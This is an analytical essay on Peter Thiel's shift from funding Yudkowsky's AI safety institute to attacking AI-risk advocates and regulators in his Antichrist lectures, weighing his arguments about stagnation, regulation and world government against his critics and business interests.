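Thiel found his final proof in an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy for MIRI. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve AI safety, or even try very hard, so the remaining aim was to help it die with slightly more dignity. He published the post on April Fools' Day, and the strategy was partly a dark joke. But his pessimism was real, and a year later he called for a worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems.

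Thiel remembers the institute's ambition to build an AI correctly but plays down its fears, which predate his first recorded gift. Ben Goertzel, the institute's former research director, remembers both the ambition and the fears. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, he describes Yudkowsky urging him to slow down and work on ethics, while also showing him Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky was designing to create AGI. Goertzel wants AGI built and is arguing against Yudkowsky, so he has a reason to make Yudkowsky look inconsistent, but his story fits the institute's early documents.

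"Luddite" is a fair, if rude, word for Yudkowsky's position on AI in 2023, but it poorly describes MIRI in 2015, when the staff were doing mathematics they hoped would make advanced AI safe to build.

Thiel's public remarks from around that time don't show a break either. In 2013 he spoke at the first summit of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work, according to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024). *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk* records a talk about *Zero to One* at which someone asked whether he was as afraid of AI as Musk was. He replied that he was "super pro-technology in all its forms" but that general AI would be like aliens landing, and would raise political questions more than economic ones. Mind Matters' *Silicon Valley Insider* reports that in November 2021 he complained that people worried a great deal about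 AGI when the real push was for "dumb" surveillance AI. His open attacks came much later, so the evidence for a change of heart in about 2015 is mainly his own memory, though his foundation's gifts to MIRI did end that year.

### From Oxford to the San Francisco lectures

Within a year of the Oxford speech, Thiel was worried about Yudkowsky's influence inside OpenAI. Keach Hagey reports in her biography of Altman that Thiel warned him at a Los Angeles party in mid-November 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half the people at OpenAI to believe in his ideas. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman shortly afterwards, but its public complaint was that he had not been consistently candid with it, so the dismissal is weak support for Thiel's theory.

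In August 2024 Thiel gave the podcaster Joe Rogan a more worried and less certain account, transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*. He said he disliked both the effective altruists and "the luddites" but thought they were "winning the arguments". He expected governments to regulate or outlaw AI as they had other technologies. He attributed the idea of "global compute governance", or controlling the world's most powerful computing resources, to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. He said it sounded "even worse" than the dangers it was meant to prevent.

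A year later he put this in religious terms. In September and October 2025 he gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco for the ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian nonprofit aimed at the technology world. The Washington Post's *What billionaire Peter Thiel said in his private ‘Antichrist lectures’* (2025) reports that the lectures sold out and lasted about two hours each, and that attendees were told to keep everything off the record.

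The public knows what Thiel said there from leaks. A journalist checked leaked transcripts against the audio for The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, and Reuters, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* had them too, so there is little doubt that they are genuine. Thiel may not have minded the leaks. *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'* (Clarke, 2025) quotes him telling the audience that secrecy was "a pretty good marketing shtick".

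In the first lecture, Thiel said that an Antichrist of the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have been an evil scientist, a Dr. Strangelove, but that the modern one is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes his next sentence, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", a reference to the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. In the second lecture, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he called Yudkowsky, Thunberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who wanted a world government to stop science. Thiel had once helped fund Yudkowsky's institute and a conference at which Bostrom spoke.

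In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who appears before the end of the world. Thiel thinks the word can mean a person, an ideology or a system of government, and he has given communism as an example. He says the figure "probably presents as a great humanitarian", perhaps as an effective altruist, in a remark quoted at the start of *EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum post explaining his views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, takes the "legionnaires" to be people who unknowingly help by building institutions that a future tyrant could use. On this reading, the charge is milder than it first sounds, although the phrase "someone like Greta or Eliezer" goes further.

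### Why Thiel fears a world government more than AI

Thiel starts from the view that technology has stagnated outside computing. Travel got faster for centuries, then slower when Concorde retired in 2003. He told Rogan that there had been no progress in curing dementia in forty or fifty years. He sees AI as the main exception, and told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* in June 2025 that without it "there's just nothing going on".

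Thiel fears economic stagnation partly because of René Girard, the French thinker who taught him at Stanford. Girard held that people want things because other people want them, which makes rivalry permanent. If the economy stops growing, people can gain only by taking from each other, and Thiel expects this to lead to a nasty struggle and then an authoritarian government.

But Thiel is not very impressed by AI. He told Douthat that it was "more than a nothing burger", roughly as important as the internet in the late 1990s, and might not be enough to end the stagnation. If so, slowing it down would do much less harm than his argument suggests. If AI proves far more powerful, slowing it down would do more harm, but the dangers would be greater too. Thiel expects a modest effect because he thinks the world already has many clever people, and that other things, such as conformity, hold them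 back. He may be right, but that doesn't make a slower pace any more harmful.

He blames fear for much of the stagnation. Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* describes an earlier talk in Paris in which he complained of a "listless" age with growing hostility to innovation, falling birth rates and too much yoga. His main example is nuclear power. He told Rogan that India's first bomb test, in 1974, was what really stopped it, because the test showed how easily a country could turn civilian reactors to military use. Governments regulated the industry so heavily that new plants became too expensive, when they could have let only some countries have reactors or set up a world authority to police everyone. In San Francisco he put the same idea in biblical terms, saying the Antichrist would win power "by talking about Armageddon non-stop"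 and would promise "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians.

Thiel concedes that AI may be dangerous, even if a would-be tyrant could exploit that danger. He has said that apocalyptic fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously". He told Rogan that the happy future Silicon Valley promises would probably turn out to be corporate propaganda, and that military competition with China would make AI "even more dangerous". He saw no good outcome from developing armed drones that choose their own targets. He also allowed that stagnation might have prevented a nuclear war. But he argues that a society with no growth would be more dangerous.

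Thiel and the people he attacks disagree mostly about whether a repressive world government or extinction is the worse risk. His opponents recognize both, and Bostrom listed both as existential risks in 2002. The usual reply to Thiel would be that extinction is worse because it is permanent, whereas people have sometimes escaped from tyranny.

The weakest part of Thiel's argument is the claim that regulating AI leads to world government. He told Douthat that the American drug and nuclear regulators already govern much of the world in practice, because other countries defer to them. But those countries defer by choice, and no world government has followed. Thiel himself says governments also dealt with nuclear power through expensive national rules. The European Union's AI Act and outside audits of AI companies, which Lichtenberg counts among the things Thiel's theory condemns, are ordinary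 regulation of this kind.

Thiel has a better case against a complete halt. In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed an agreement under which governments would track powerful chips and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. In 2019 Bostrom argued that if a future invention made it easy enough to destroy civilisation, only intensive surveillance and strong global governance might prevent it. He was exploring a hypothesis and didn't call for such a regime at once. An enforced treaty between states would fall short of a single world state, but it would understandably alarm a libertarian.

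Thiel also gave Rogan a reason to think that less enforcement would be needed. Rogan said that China would race ahead whatever America did. Thiel replied, without fully believing it, that the Chinese Communist Party cares so much about control that it might restrain AI by itself, as it had restrained its big internet companies.

Some people in AI safety share his milder concerns. *EA as Antichrist* points to an essay by Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, that makes many of the same arguments without invoking religion.

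### Thiel's business interests

Lichtenberg's main objection is that Thiel's Antichrist looks "exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". Thiel cofounded Palantir, which sells surveillance and data-analysis software to governments, and his venture firm owns shares in OpenAI. According to Reason, Thiel used his third San Francisco lecture to list tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as features of an "Antichrist-like system", and complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money".

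Thiel's interests are a good reason to read him sceptically, but they probably don't explain his whole position. He already opposed slowing AI down in 2007, when he was funding the institute and had much less to gain from the industry. Lichtenberg himself thinks the theology may well be sincere. His more serious complaint is that if people who want to regulate AI are serving the Antichrist, nobody can sensibly discuss whether a particular rule is good.

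Douthat raised a related problem in their interview, telling Thiel that an Antichrist who wanted to control the world would find Palantir's tools very useful. Thiel answered that there were many possible scenarios and that he obviously didn't think he was doing that. The reply was thin for someone who in 2021 had named surveillance as the more pressing AI danger. He has at least admitted that face recognition could give China's rulers stronger "Leninist controls". He also told his San Francisco audience that the United States was a natural candidate for both the Antichrist and the *katechon*, the force that holds the Antichrist back in another of Paul's letters.

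### Rome and the theologians

Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March. The Rome talks ran for four days and were private and closed to the press, according to ReligiousLiberty.TV's *Thiel Takes His Antichrist Roadshow to Rome* (2026). *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) reported that Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous". Thiel gives his own version of these lectures in *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a First Things essay he wrote with his friend Sam Wolfe.

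The essay is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI, who died in 2022. Thiel and Wolfe argue that Benedict believed he was living in the end times but only hinted at it until he was very old. They think he saw something of the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. They compare Küng with the Antichrist in a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, a humanitarian who wins the world over with a book about universal peace. The essay mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that frighten young people, and doesn't discuss regulating it. Lichtenberg reads the essay as a portrait of a technology regulator, but that part of the theory comes from the lectures.

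Catholic readers disagree about the essay's claim. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts that Thiel and Wolfe have shown what Benedict believed. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) argues that Thiel misunderstands him. In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow (2026) calls Thiel's opening remark that nobody else talks about the Antichrist "odd (and untrue)" and points to a small academic literature on the subject. Even if Thiel and Wolfe are right about Benedict, his fears about modern Christianity do not show that AI laws are a step towards tyranny.

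The Jesuit theologian Antonio Spadaro objected that Thiel was turning the Gospel into a tool for geopolitical analysis. Yuin Labs' *Termites* quotes him as saying that, in Thiel's view, any attempt to regulate AI becomes "a preparation for the reign of the Antichrist".

The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver is an especially awkward critic for Thiel because, as Farrow notes, he introduced Thiel to the German jurist Carl Schmitt's ideas about the *katechon*. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, Palaver (2025) rejects the idea that Christians need a political power to restrain the Antichrist and argues that Girard considered sincere faith enough. Thiel partly agrees about the danger of such a power, since he has said that the *katechon* might itself become the Antichrist.

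His use of "peace and safety" is also unusual. *EA as Antichrist* explains that most interpreters think Paul meant people would feel secure and be surprised by Christ's return, not that the phrase would be the Antichrist's slogan. On that reading, people who warn about AI could say that Thiel is offering false reassurance.

Thiel's published answer to his Roman critics is mostly a joke. He recalls that a priest who had not attended wondered publicly whether Thiel should burn at the stake for heresy "against the liberal consensus". He adds that he is a Protestant and had only hoped to be "more Catholic than the average Catholic" by listening to Benedict.

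### Nashville and the call to slow down

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 June, at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado, Thiel accused Leo of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent", according to the National Catholic Reporter. The accusation makes sense only if China would not also hold back on AI, but Thiel had told Rogan that it might.

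Thiel already distrusted Pope Leo before the encyclical. In the San Francisco lectures, he had worried that Vice President JD Vance, whose career he had backed, was "too close to the Pope". He hoped for more conflict between the two men because he feared a single power over church and state.

He went further in two private lectures in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October 2026. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026), published in *Fortune*, summarises recordings that Politico obtained. Thiel said that Pope Leo and former president Barack Obama were using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular. He claimed that Leo had needed something to distract people from the Church's child sex abuse scandals, "and he found it in AI", and that Obama knew the Democrats had no ideas, "but they can at least oppose AI".

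The reported passages contain no evidence for either motive. Obama had in fact urged Democrats that September to develop a clear AI plan, rather than offer simple opposition, and to prepare for a public conversation about policy if they won back the House of Representatives.

Thiel also said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". He had told Altman something similar about Yudkowsky three years earlier. But by now the heads of AI companies also wanted to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Altman and Musk, OpenAI's original co-chairs, publicly backed him.

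Amodei addressed his call to the industry, and companies could slow down without the world government that Thiel fears. But if one refused, the others would have to decide whether to slow down without it or ask governments to step in.
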